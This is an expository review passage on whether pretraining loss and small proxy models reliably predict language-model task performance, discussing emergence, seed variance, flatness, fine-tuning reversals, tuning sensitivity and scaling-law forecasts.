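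Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the apparent jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. They reasoned, as in the exact-match calculation above, that the probability of getting each token right can improve smoothly while the share of perfect answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. They proposed measures that give partial credit, such as token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct an answer. In the 40-token example, the expected number of wrong tokens is about 8, 4 and 1.2 for the three models, with no jump. Quanta Magazine reports that in their addition results, models got steadily more of the digits right as the number of parameters increased.

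*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports jumps that this argument does not explain. The team trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested checkpoints on 12 datasets. They also trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. The smaller models improved smoothly on HellaSwag and on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, but stayed close to chance on MMLU and GSM8K.

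In the longer runs, accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K began to rise when pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, whatever the size of the model. Chinese counterparts of the two tests had about the same threshold. Du and colleagues therefore define emergence by loss. If η is the threshold and L the pretraining loss, then

performance above chance = 0 if L ≥ η, and f(L) if L < η

where f(L) rises as L falls. For a fixed amount of training text, loss depends on model size, so a threshold in loss looks like a threshold in size. But a small model can also get below it by training on more text. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their tokenizer and mixture of text, as Du and colleagues acknowledge when they warn against comparing losses across corpora.

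One way to check whether the metric was responsible for the near-chance scores is to measure the probability that models gave to the correct MMLU option. This probability also stayed near 25% until the loss reached the threshold. Each question involves only one choice, so gradual progress isn't hidden by multiplying many probabilities together.

Du and colleagues also used the Brier score, one of the continuous measures in Schaeffer and colleagues' paper. It adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. On four-option questions, a model that ignores the question and always gives probability 1 to option A has an average score of 1.5, while one that ignores the question and gives 0.25 to each option scores 0.75. An improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 can therefore look like smooth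 progress when the model has only learned to be less confident. In Du and colleagues' runs, the Brier score improved before the loss reached the threshold but did not get below 0.75 until then.

Du and colleagues applied the same reasoning to four tasks for which Schaeffer and colleagues had reported smooth Brier scores. By their calculation, only the largest model did better than guessing. This result is less certain because they had to infer how Schaeffer and colleagues had scaled the scores.

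Schaeffer and colleagues explain why long written answers can seem to become correct all at once, which probably accounts for part of the jump on GSM8K. This cannot explain the results on MMLU, where Du and colleagues suggest that the questions are harder than those in HellaSwag. The answer format may matter as much. If Du and colleagues scored option letters, as is usual for MMLU, their threshold could partly be the point at which models learn to use the letters. However, they report smooth improvement on RACE, a reading test that they prompted in a similar way.

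Du and colleagues' result means that a continuous metric is not enough by itself to rank proxies. If the probability of the correct letter is flat, measuring it more finely will not help, and the developer may have to measure the probability of other text, such as the full answer.

### Random seeds near a threshold

Most studies of emergence train one model of each size, so they cannot separate the effect of size from luck. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, with some models able to add the longer numbers and others mostly failing. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success once most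 models succeeded. Someone who trained one model per size could see a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on the seeds.

The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token of the answer, so exact-match scoring did not cause them. Models also needed a minimum size to succeed. For example, models with fewer than three layers never learned to add longer numbers. But with some seeds, models succeeded well below the size at which success became typical.

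The researchers found a similar pattern on MMLU. Training many language models from scratch was impractical, so they took the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B and reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values. They then trained it further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 runs for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored close to 0%, far below the 25% expected by chance, because the models did not produce valid option letters. At 10% MMLU, one group of runs stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more. When MMLU made up more than 20%, all 80 runs scored around chance or better. A model three times as large reliably scored at or above chance with the 10% mixture.

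At 10%, the runs' losses on MMLU answers also formed two clusters, while their pretraining losses formed only one. Two runs could therefore have almost the same loss on general text even though only one had learned the answer format. The exact percentages may not carry over to ordinary pretraining runs, because these were repaired models. Still, a developer who trains one proxy model per corpus near such a threshold could mistake a lucky seed for a better corpus.

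Recent work partly supports both positions. Lourie and colleagues write that well-chosen metrics reduce irregular scaling on tasks but do not eliminate it, citing Du and Zhao for the second point. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, reports that sharp transitions also occur in continuous metrics and in the losses on individual examples.

### Small size and little training

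Models with about a billion parameters can still do better than guessing. Among the 2024 models that Gu and colleagues tested on MMLU with option letters, Qwen2-0.5B scored 45.3%, DCLM-1B 48.5% and Qwen2-1.5B 56.5%. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, scored 26.2% in the same format. Qwen2-0.5B has less than half as many parameters as TinyLlama, so its higher score must come from differences in training or design.

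Newer small models can do harder tasks. OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-1B*, a 2026 model from the MiniCPM project, has 1.08 billion parameters. Compared with other open models of its size, it is strongest in code generation, difficult reasoning and the use of software tools. But after pretraining, its developers also trained it on 400 billion tokens of example responses, then used reinforcement learning and distillation, in which a model learns from stronger teacher models. These last two steps alone raised its average score on maths, code and instruction-following by about 16 points.

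A proxy usually gets much less pretraining than a finished small model and none of this later training, so near-chance scores are likely to remain a problem for proxies even as finished small models improve.

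## Controlled experiments on loss and task performance

When small proxy models score near chance on tasks, loss may be the only measure that distinguishes them. Several teams have tested whether loss can substitute for task scores by training models that differ in one respect, such as size, data or learning rate. Models with equal loss did about equally well on tasks in some experiments but not in others. In one experiment, the model with lower loss usually did worse after further training.

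### Models with equal loss

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, looked for models with the same pretraining loss but different task results. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on natural text, so they used artificial text from three generators whose probabilities they could calculate: a random grammar, a hidden Markov model (which produces words from a sequence of hidden states) and OPT, an existing language model. For the grammar, the lowest possible loss was 3.196, and large enough models came very close to it.

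The transformers had 2 to 730 million parameters. They learned to fill in a hidden token from the text on both sides, as the older model BERT does, rather than predict the next token. Each task on the grammar's text was to identify the grammatical category at a certain place in a sentence. In most tests, Liu and colleagues froze the model and trained only a simple classifier on its internal representations, a method called linear probing.

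The experiments produced models with equal loss in three ways. The first was to keep training after the loss had stopped falling, and accuracy on the tasks kept rising. The second was to use a larger model. After the loss had levelled off, increasing model size still improved probe results by 6.9% on text from the grammar, 4.5% on text from the hidden Markov model and 2.0% on text from OPT. The third was to add a training objective designed to damage task performance without changing the loss. The table gives results for models with 235 million parameters on two of the grammar tasks.

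| Model | Pretraining loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table is an imaginary model whose internal representation of a sentence is just the list of correct probabilities. It has a perfect loss and the worst task results. Loss depends only on a model's output probabilities, while a probe or further training uses its internal representations. Very different representations can produce the same probabilities.

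The adversarial result proves that this can happen, but no developer trains a model that way. The results for longer training and larger size are more relevant, though they come from models whose loss could hardly fall any further. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reaching this point on real large-scale data was too expensive, and a proxy model is normally far from it.

### Flatness

Liu and colleagues explain these differences by flatness, which measures how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. Suppose that we add random noise with variance s² to each parameter of a model at a minimum of the loss. For small noise, the average effect is

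rise in loss ≈ ½ × s² × Tr(H)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. Its trace, Tr(H), sums the curvature over all parameters, so a flat minimum has a small trace. On a third grammar task, the ordinary 235-million-parameter model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the adversarial model had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. Because of the adversarial model's larger trace, the same noise would raise its loss 2.4 times as much. Ordinary models above 9 million parameters all had nearly the same loss, but as size increased, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 and accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

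Noise in the gradient can explain why training finds flat minima. Each training step uses a small batch of text, so its gradient differs from the gradient over all text. Because text is never fully predictable, this noise persists even when the loss can't fall any further, and the parameters keep moving among solutions with the same loss. Liu and colleagues prove that, for the simplest training algorithm, the noise is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most, and that this makes the parameters drift towards solutions with a smaller trace. The number of steps needed for a given amount of drift is proportional to 1/η², where η is the learning rate. Larger models have an advantage because they can reproduce any smaller model's solution and may also have flatter ones.

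The proof assumes a model already at the lowest possible loss and a learning rate close to zero, and the experiments used a different algorithm, AdamW. Liu and colleagues also prove that flatness helps with a task, but only for a one-layer transformer and a language made of brackets. Such a network can predict a hidden bracket by counting the others or by memorising sentences with random features. Both solutions are perfect on the pretraining text, but the flattest solution uses counting, so it also works on sequences where the brackets don't balance. For the other models, the evidence that flatness helps is a correlation.

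*Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that random changes to a model's parameters improve its reasoning scores more often in larger models, in tests on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026), Dufour, Gardès and colleagues kept the parameters fixed and instead added a random bias to the model's output scores, which worked as well or better on most reasoning tasks. They attribute the gains to producing varied outputs and then selecting or voting among them. This explanation doesn't require larger models to lie in a better region of parameter space.

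### Predicting results after fine-tuning

Many developers fine-tune a pretrained model, which means training it further on examples of a task. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) tested whether perplexity can predict which of two models will perform better after fine-tuning. They took a model with a billion parameters and continued its pretraining on 100 billion tokens in 50 ways, varying the training objective, the learning rate, the mixture of data, and the filtering and labelling of documents. Then they fine-tuned every variant on the same tasks.

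The 50 variants form 1,225 pairs. The table shows how often each measure, taken before fine-tuning, picked the model that did better after it.

| Measure before fine-tuning | Common-sense questions | Questions with a retrieved document | Questions answered from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token perplexity | 33.2% | 38.0% | 35.4% |
| Perplexity on hidden spans of text | 70.3% | 62.2% | 60.9% |
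| Score on questions with a retrieved document, from five examples in the prompt | 69.6% | 76.6% | 70.4% |

Next-token perplexity was wrong in more than 60% of pairs, whereas a measure unrelated to the outcome would be wrong in about half. A developer would therefore have done better by choosing the model with the worse perplexity. Perplexity was also least accurate for the pairs with the largest differences after fine-tuning, where noise matters least.

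The training objective is probably part of the cause. Some variants were trained with span corruption, in which the model restores missing stretches of text, or with a mixture of span corruption and next-token prediction. These objectives often produced better fine-tuned models, but they train the model less on next-token prediction, which perplexity measures. The best model on common-sense questions, at 75.4%, was trained with span corruption and had a perplexity of 3.27, the worst of the 50. One of the models with the best perplexity, 2.53, was trained with next-token prediction and scored 69.8%.

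Differences in training objective can't be the only reason perplexity misleads, because it was an even worse guide to task performance when only the learning rate varied. Zeng and colleagues trained models with each of seven objectives at five learning rates on the same data. Their published scores include 67 untied pairs of models that differ only in learning rate, and the model with lower perplexity did better on common-sense tasks in only 11 of them. Higher learning rates usually led to worse perplexity but better performance after fine-tuning. For ordinary next-token prediction, though, the fine-tuned scores ranged only from 69.8% to 71.0%, so the reversal matters less for the objective most developers use.

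Changing only the data mixture gave less lopsided results: the model with lower perplexity had better task performance in 11 of 29 comparable pairs. This is surprising because earlier work suggests that changing the data is the main reason loss misleads.

Some of the published scores look like errors. Two pairs of variants with different training have identical results on every measure, and one model scores 0.15 on questions answered from memory, where all the others score between 34.9 and 39.1. These errors would affect too few pairs to explain an accuracy of about 35%.

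Zeng and colleagues also trained a classifier to compare two models using five measures together. It was right for 73% to 75% of pairs, depending on the task. A developer using its rankings would have needed to fine-tune only the top seven or eight candidates to include the best one.

### Why later training can change the order

Task scores before fine-tuning can also mislead. One of Zeng and colleagues' variants, trained on a mixture that was about a quarter code, scored 1.2 on questions answered from memory when prompted with examples, while nearly all the others scored between 16 and 22. After fine-tuning, it scored 37.7, about the same as the rest. Its earlier training had apparently stored many of the answers, but it couldn't produce them in the required form until it was fine-tuned.

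*No Second Run* (2026) gives similar evidence from a larger, mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about 3 billion of its roughly 30 billion parameters for each token. The researchers fine-tuned 23 checkpoints of the model on the same small dataset. They gave the 13 early checkpoints two passes through the data, because early checkpoints are worse at following instructions, and gave the 10 later ones a single pass. They ranked the two groups separately. The scores before fine-tuning did not fully show how much each checkpoint could gain.

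For most models in *No Second Run*, the score rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the amount of fine-tuning data. If two checkpoints' lines have different slopes, which one scores higher depends on how much data the developer uses. For example, a checkpoint that starts two points behind but gains one point more per doubling will catch up after two doublings. *No Second Run* compares benchmark scores before and after fine-tuning, so it doesn't directly test loss.

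Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found that models can score alike even after fine-tuning and then diverge with further training. They made six copies of a partly pretrained model and gave each a different final 500 million tokens of pretraining, at most 1% of what the model had already seen. After identical fine-tuning, the copies scored within about one point of each other on instruction following, refusals and general capability. They then went through the same next stage of training and ended up with very different results, whether that stage used preferences between answers or reinforcement learning.

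More pretraining doesn't always produce a better fine-tuned model either. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from one pretraining run on the same dataset of conversations. Later checkpoints had lower loss on conversations from that dataset, but their loss on a different set of conversations levelled off or got slightly worse. In direct comparisons, chat models made from the later checkpoints beat the one made from the final checkpoint about half the time.

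### Experiments in which loss predicts task results

The evidence for relying on loss comes mainly from models tested without fine-tuning. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used more than 6,000 checkpoints to test which training choices change the relation between loss on general text and loss on correct answers. They trained a 417-million-parameter Llama-style transformer and a 420-million-parameter Mamba model, which has no attention, and added results from public models. For each set-up, they plotted one loss against the other. Then they changed one part of the training, retrained from scratch, and checked whether the new models fell on the same curve.

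Apart from the training data, only the tokenizer and the architecture shifted the curve, and their effects were small. Model size, context length, learning rate and learning rate schedule had almost no effect. The table compares the two designs after about 8 billion tokens of training.

| Training corpus | Loss on that corpus, both designs | Average task loss, Llama | Average task loss, Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
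| C4 | 3.17 | 4.78 | 4.75 |
| The Pile | 2.75 | 4.68 | 4.70 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 4.04 | 3.88 |

With the same data, the two designs had the same loss and similar task losses, but some gaps remained. With FineWeb-Edu, Llama's loss on ARC-Easy was 5.73 and Mamba's was 5.27, which means Mamba gave the tokens of the correct answers about 1.6 times the probability that Llama did. The tests also consist mostly of short questions, so they would mostly miss a weakness in recalling details from earlier in a passage. Arora and colleagues found large differences between architectures in this ability.

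Some public models also deviated from the expected curve, possibly because they used the same parameters to represent input tokens and to predict the next token. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite other work in which gradually adding layers during training clearly changed the relation between perplexity and task accuracy.

This study measures loss on correct answers rather than accuracy. The loss curve for ARC-Challenge is smooth even for a Mamba model that never did better than chance on it. A smooth curve is useful when accuracy is uninformative, but it doesn't show whether a lower loss will eventually produce more correct answers.

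To get enough data points, Mayilvahanan and colleagues also used checkpoints from long runs in place of models trained for a shorter time. *EvoLM* (2025) warns against this. It found that checkpoints taken at 20 and 40 billion tokens during a 160-billion-token run did worse on general and maths tasks than models whose training was planned for those lengths. This would affect the conclusion about data only if the relation between the two losses also differed for such checkpoints.

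Lourie and colleagues use the term "perplexity-capability correspondence" for the link between loss and ability among models with the same training data. They checked it with two kinds of transformer that differ in where they place the layers that rescale the network's internal signals. When they plotted accuracy against pretraining loss for several tasks that small models can partly do, such as ARC-Easy, both kinds followed the same trend.

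### Repeated and paraphrased data

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, tested whether the pattern holds when developers run out of new text. They trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters on between 30 million and 30 billion fresh tokens from Dolma-3, an open corpus. They then extended the training by repeating the text or by adding paraphrases written by another small model, in styles such as tables and lists of questions and answers. The formula for loss has one new element:

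L = E + A/N^a + B/(D + ηD′)^b

D is the number of fresh tokens and D′ the number of repeated or paraphrased ones. η is the value of one repeated or paraphrased token relative to a fresh one, from 0 to 1, and does not denote the learning rate here. For a 600-million-parameter model with 12 billion fresh tokens, the fitted formula gives an η of about 0.70 for three extra passes through the text. The 36 billion repeated tokens therefore reduce the loss as much as about 25 billion fresh ones would.

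This calculation is useful in practice only if models with the same loss perform equally well on tasks, however they reached that loss. Qin and colleagues therefore plotted task results against loss on held-out text from Dolma-3. They used bits per byte on the correct response for tasks on which small models score close to chance, including GSM8K and a code-writing test, and average accuracy for five easier tests. In each plot, the models fell on a single curve, regardless of their size and whether they had trained on fresh, repeated or paraphrased text.

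The paraphrases did not move the curve, even though they changed the style of the text considerably. But all the text, including the text used to measure loss, came from Dolma-3 documents, so the result doesn't show whether a developer can use loss to choose between two unrelated corpora. The curves also show averages over several tasks, which can hide opposite changes on individual tasks.

### Differences in design

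These experiments seem to contradict each other, but they compared different kinds of models and measured different outcomes.

| Experiment | How the models differed | Outcome | Did loss predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Training time, size or algorithm, near the lowest possible loss | Mostly accuracy of a classifier trained on the representations | No |
| Zeng and colleagues | Objective, learning rate or data, at one size | Accuracy after fine-tuning | No |
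| Mayilvahanan and colleagues | Size, architecture, tokenizer or settings, with the same data | Loss on correct answers without fine-tuning | Mostly |
| Qin and colleagues | Size, amount of data, and use of repeats or paraphrases | Loss on correct answers and accuracy, without fine-tuning | Yes |

One important difference between the two studies is the range of losses. Qin and colleagues' formula gives a loss of about 6.8 for a 14-million-parameter model trained on 280 million tokens, and about 2.5 for a 600-million-parameter model trained on 30 billion tokens. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, the losses of 48 of the 50 models were within 0.1 nats of each other.

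Suppose, for illustration, that accuracy rises by 2 points for every 0.1 nats of improvement in loss, and that other factors shift each model's accuracy randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point. If two models are 1 nat apart, the one with lower loss will almost always be more accurate. If they are 0.02 nats apart, the expected difference in accuracy is 0.4 points, and the one with lower loss will be more accurate only about 61% of the time. A plot of accuracy against loss across many model sizes could show a tight curve in both cases. Developers choosing between two settings for a model of fixed size usually face the second case.

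A narrow range explains why loss might be little better than guessing, but not why its predictions were right only about 35% of the time. Fine-tuning seems to be part of the reason. Zeng and colleagues also tested their models on common-sense questions before fine-tuning, with an example in the prompt. Among pairs that differ only in learning rate, the model with lower perplexity had the better prompted score in 42 of 66 cases without ties (64%), compared with 16% after fine-tuning. The difference is clearest for span corruption. As the learning rate rose from 0.00025 to 0.001, perplexity worsened and the prompted score fell from 60.3% to 56.5%, but the fine-tuned score rose from 70.3% to 75.4%.

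This does not hold for every task. Over the same range of learning rates, the prompted score on questions with a retrieved document rose from 36.5 to 42.5. So a model with worse perplexity can also score higher on a task before fine-tuning.

Liu and colleagues' theory suggests why a higher learning rate might help with fine-tuning. The drift towards flatter solutions is proportional to the square of the learning rate, so a tenfold increase would speed it up a hundredfold. But Zeng and colleagues did not measure flatness, and the theory requires models to be near the lowest possible loss, which theirs probably were not. A simpler explanation may be that all 50 models started from the same pretrained one, and a low learning rate keeps a model close to its starting point. Zeng and colleagues measured perplexity on the Pile. If the pretrained model already predicted the Pile well, a higher learning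 rate could have made those predictions worse while the model learned more from its new data. Fine-tuning Qin and colleagues' models, which were trained from scratch, would be a good way to distinguish between these explanations.

The current evidence for using loss as a guide to task performance is strongest when the models being compared all learn next-token prediction from the same data and get little further training before use. This is a significant restriction, because most finished models get a great deal of further training.

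### Sensitivity to tuning

Even if loss is the right measure, a small model's loss may depend more on how well the developer tuned it than on the choice being tested. Lourie and colleagues trained models with many random combinations of settings such as the learning rate. The share of combinations that gave a loss within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable was 7.9% at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million.

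These shares determine how many combinations a developer has to try. If a share p of the combinations is good enough, the chance of finding at least one in n random attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With four attempts, the chance is 73% for the larger model but only 28% for the smaller one, which needs 16 attempts to reach 73%. The margin of 0.1 bits per character is also generous. With a tokenizer that averages 4.56 characters per token, it equals about 0.32 nats per token, many times the difference that a developer usually wants to detect.

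This is why Lourie and colleagues found no scaling law in their small models with 4 combinations per size. With 16 the law had not fully appeared, with 64 it was visible but gave poor forecasts, and it was accurate only with 256. Other details, such as which parameters to count, mattered less, but lowering the learning rate towards the end of training cut the squared error of the forecasts by 98%.

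They explain the change with size by an effective number of hyperparameters, g, which is the number of independent directions in which the settings noticeably affect the loss near the best combination. The expected gap between the best loss found in M random attempts and the best possible loss shrinks in proportion to M^(−2/g). Four times as many attempts therefore reduce the gap to a quarter when g = 2 and to a sixteenth when g = 1. In their experiments g fell towards 1 as models grew, so larger models are easier to tune.

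Small models also take little compute to train. If data grows in proportion to model size, one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million or about 65,000 at 4 million. Lourie and colleagues compared two transformer designs: pre-norm, which rescales before each block of the network, and post-norm, which rescales afterwards. They trained 128 pre-norm models at each of three sizes. For post-norm, they trained about 500 models at each of the two smaller sizes and 128 at the largest. Pre-norm had the better loss at the sizes they tested and was easier to tune.

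Forecasts for much larger models were less certain. In these forecasts, post-norm eventually overtook pre-norm when Lourie and colleagues fitted a separate lowest possible loss E for each design, but not when they assumed the same E for both. Small models' losses are so far above E that they provide little information about it, and independent samples of 128 runs per size gave very different estimates. Lourie and colleagues therefore advise against choosing a design by its extrapolated final loss, and give more weight to differences near the sizes tested.

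Thorough tuning makes the comparison of losses fair, but it can't correct for cases where lower loss goes with worse task performance. For five of Zeng and colleagues' seven objectives, the lowest of the five learning rates gave the best perplexity, so a developer who tuned by perplexity would have chosen it. Yet for four of those five objectives, models trained at any of the other four rates did better on common-sense questions after fine-tuning, and for the fifth, models trained at three of the four did.

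## Surveys of how often loss predicts accuracy

Each controlled experiment covers only a few tasks, so other researchers have plotted loss against accuracy for dozens of tasks to find out how often the two are closely related. Two of the best-known results come from the same models but seem to contradict each other. One team forecast a large model's average accuracy almost exactly by first predicting its loss, while another found a regular relation between loss and accuracy on only 39% of tasks.

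### Forecasting an average score

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three open corpora: C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. They measured each model's loss on C4 and its average error over 17 tasks, where error is the share of questions a model gets wrong. Among models trained on the same corpus, the average error followed a curve:

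average error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

L is the loss, ε is the error the curve approaches at very high loss, and k and γ determine how fast the error falls as the loss decreases. The 2024 version of the paper gives the constants for RedPajama as ε = 0.857, k = 2.21 and γ = 0.715. With these values, reducing the loss from 3.5 to 3.0 lowers the average error from 68% to 60%, and reducing it further to 2.5 lowers it to 49%.

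Gadre and colleagues then used this curve for two-step prediction. For the first step they rewrote the Chinchilla formula in terms of training compute C and the number of training tokens per parameter M, assuming the same exponent for model size and data:

L = E + (a × M^η + b × M^(−η)) / C^η

For a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens of RedPajama, the forecast loss is about 2.46 and the forecast average error is about 48%. The error forecast was off by 0.05% of the true value. It was off by 0.14% for a model of the same size trained on C4, by 2.94% for one trained on RefinedWeb, and by 3.6% for a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens of RedPajama.

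The small models behind each forecast took about 1,000 GPU-hours to train, compared with 17,000 for one 6.9-billion-parameter model. About 100 GPU-hours were enough to predict only the losses of both large RedPajama models, to within 0.7%. Most of the extra compute went to a model with 1.4 billion parameters, and without it the 0.05% error rose to 10.6%. Gadre and colleagues fitted a curve with three constants to only six models, so the near-perfect forecast was probably partly luck.

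They also ranked their nine largest models by predicted error, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with the true one. This is weak evidence that the method can choose between corpora, because the nine models differed in size and amount of training as well as in corpus, and three of them had been used in fitting the curves.

### Averaging and selecting tasks

Forecasts for single tasks were much worse. The table gives the forecast errors for the 6.9-billion-parameter models, as percentages of the true error rate. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

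| Training corpus | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.94% |

If a model's true error rate were 30%, a forecast with a relative error of 80% would be either 54% or 6%. The single-task forecasts were also unstable. When Gadre and colleagues left out the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the relative error of the C4 forecast fell from 29.0% to 0.9% for ARC-Easy but rose from 16.8% to 96.2% for OpenBookQA.

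Average scores across tasks are easier to predict than scores on single tasks because deviations on different tasks partly cancel. If 17 scores each deviated from their trends by about 10 points, independently of one another, their average would deviate by about 10 ÷ √17, or 2.4 points. For a developer who cares about only one of the tasks, the deviation would still be about 10 points.

The choice of tasks also matters. Gadre and colleagues started with 46 and kept those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points or more above chance. This filter is a sensible way to reduce noise, but it removes tasks on which small models score near chance, including MMLU and ARC-Challenge. Developers most need another measure for these tasks.

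Gadre and colleagues checked this choice by averaging over all 46 tasks, and the forecasts were still within 3%. However, a task on which every model guesses adds an easily predicted constant to the average, so forecasts of the average can be accurate even if the method can't predict when models will start to improve on the harder tasks. When Gadre and colleagues kept only the few tasks on which small models did best, the forecasts became much worse.

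### The 39% result

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie and colleagues looked at the same 46 tasks one at a time. They counted a task as predictable if performance was nearly linear in a transformed loss, such as the exponential in Gadre and colleagues' formula. Only 18 tasks (39%) met this criterion.

They sorted the other 28 into five groups. On "inverse" tasks, models did worse as their loss improved, and on "nonmonotonic" tasks the trend changed direction. "Noisy" tasks had a trend with a lot of scatter, while "trendless" tasks had no clear trend. On "breakthrough" tasks, performance followed an S-shaped curve, which is hard to extrapolate from its flat beginning.

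Lourie and colleagues described curves for which they already had all the results. They did not hold back any large models and try to predict their scores, so the 39% is not the probability that a forecast will succeed. A task can fit a straight line overall and still be hard to forecast from its smallest models. A forecast for a task with no trend could also be correct, if it predicted that a larger model would still score at chance.

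The 39% figure is also not the share of model pairs that loss ranks correctly. Even on a noisy task, a model with a much lower loss might nearly always score higher. The figure also depends on how tasks are classified. An S-shaped formula might fit some of the breakthrough tasks, and the paper gives no numerical cut-off for a close fit, so another researcher might classify some tasks differently.

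Even if the 46 tasks were a random sample of all benchmarks, the 95% range for the true share would be about 25% to 53%. The result is good evidence that irregular trends are common among standard benchmarks, but the exact percentage has little meaning outside this collection.

### Changes in data and test set-up

As with CoQA, Lourie and colleagues found that the comparison between training corpora on HellaSwag depended on the validation text. When they plotted accuracy against loss on C4, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama followed the same curve. When they instead used loss on text in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared much more accurate at a given loss.

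Gadre and colleagues had reported that the choice of validation text was not critical, since average error followed an exponential curve whether they measured loss on C4, RedPajama or RefinedWeb. That finding concerns the curve's shape, which can stay the same even if changing the validation text shifts the curves for two training corpora relative to each other. A developer choosing between the corpora needs to know those relative positions.

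Lourie and colleagues tested the effect of other details using models from DataDecide, a project on choosing pretraining data. They measured the C4 loss of 200 checkpoints, which covered five model sizes between 20 million and 1 billion parameters, five corpora and eight points in training. Ten tasks appeared in both studies, and three of them show how much the trends can differ.

| Task | Gadre and colleagues' models | DataDecide models |
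|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Changes direction | Regular improvement |
| BoolQ | Improvement | No clear trend |
| MMLU | Improvement | Improvement, with a different shape and amount of noise |

The two projects used different architectures, prompts and answer formats, and Gadre and colleagues' version of CommonsenseQA had fewer answer options. The BoolQ result is simpler to explain, because the DataDecide models covered too narrow a range of losses for the trend to be visible. The failure to find a trend there is therefore little evidence that loss and accuracy are unrelated.

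### Predicting accuracy from compute

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, dispute the view that task accuracy is inherently unreliable to forecast. The team, at Apple, skipped the loss and fitted accuracy directly to training compute:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy and C is training compute, while A and α are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that chance level became 0 and a perfect score stayed at 1:

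Q = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

This formula gives an S-shaped curve for accuracy plotted against the logarithm of compute. Suppose α is 0.30, so ten times as much compute halves −ln Q. If −ln Q starts at 4.8, four successive tenfold increases in compute raise Q from 0.8% to 9%, 30%, 55% and then 74%.

Krajewski and colleagues carried out 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens. Most runs used a mixture of web text, code and maths. To test the formula, they fitted it to models trained with at most 6 × 10^21 arithmetic operations and 20 tokens per parameter, then predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Over 12 benchmarks, the predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average. The error was 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, but 5.6 on GSM8K.

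They compared this method with two-step prediction, using either a straight line or a logistic curve to convert loss to accuracy. The direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, against 4.4 for the straight line and 4.7 for the logistic curve. They argue that two-step prediction compounds errors, because an error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted accuracy. For example, on Gadre and colleagues' RedPajama curve, an error of 0.05 nats near a loss of 2.46 shifts the predicted average accuracy by about 1.4 points. Any error in the curve itself would add to this.

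The comparison seems to leave out the maths and code tests, because its averages match the results for just five multiple-choice benchmarks (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag). It also didn't include Gadre and colleagues' exponential curve.

Krajewski and colleagues' own results partly support the use of loss. With the training data fixed, as in the controlled experiments, loss on C4 explained over 97% of the variation in accuracy on each of six benchmarks. On ARC-Easy, accuracy typically deviated from the fitted curve by 1.1 points, which could still hide the difference between two training choices.

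The direct formula also can't replace loss in every use. Its only input is compute, so it gives the same prediction for two corpora unless a developer fits it to each one separately. Each fit requires a series of models trained on that corpus, with accuracies good enough to fit a curve.

### Forecasts from models at chance level

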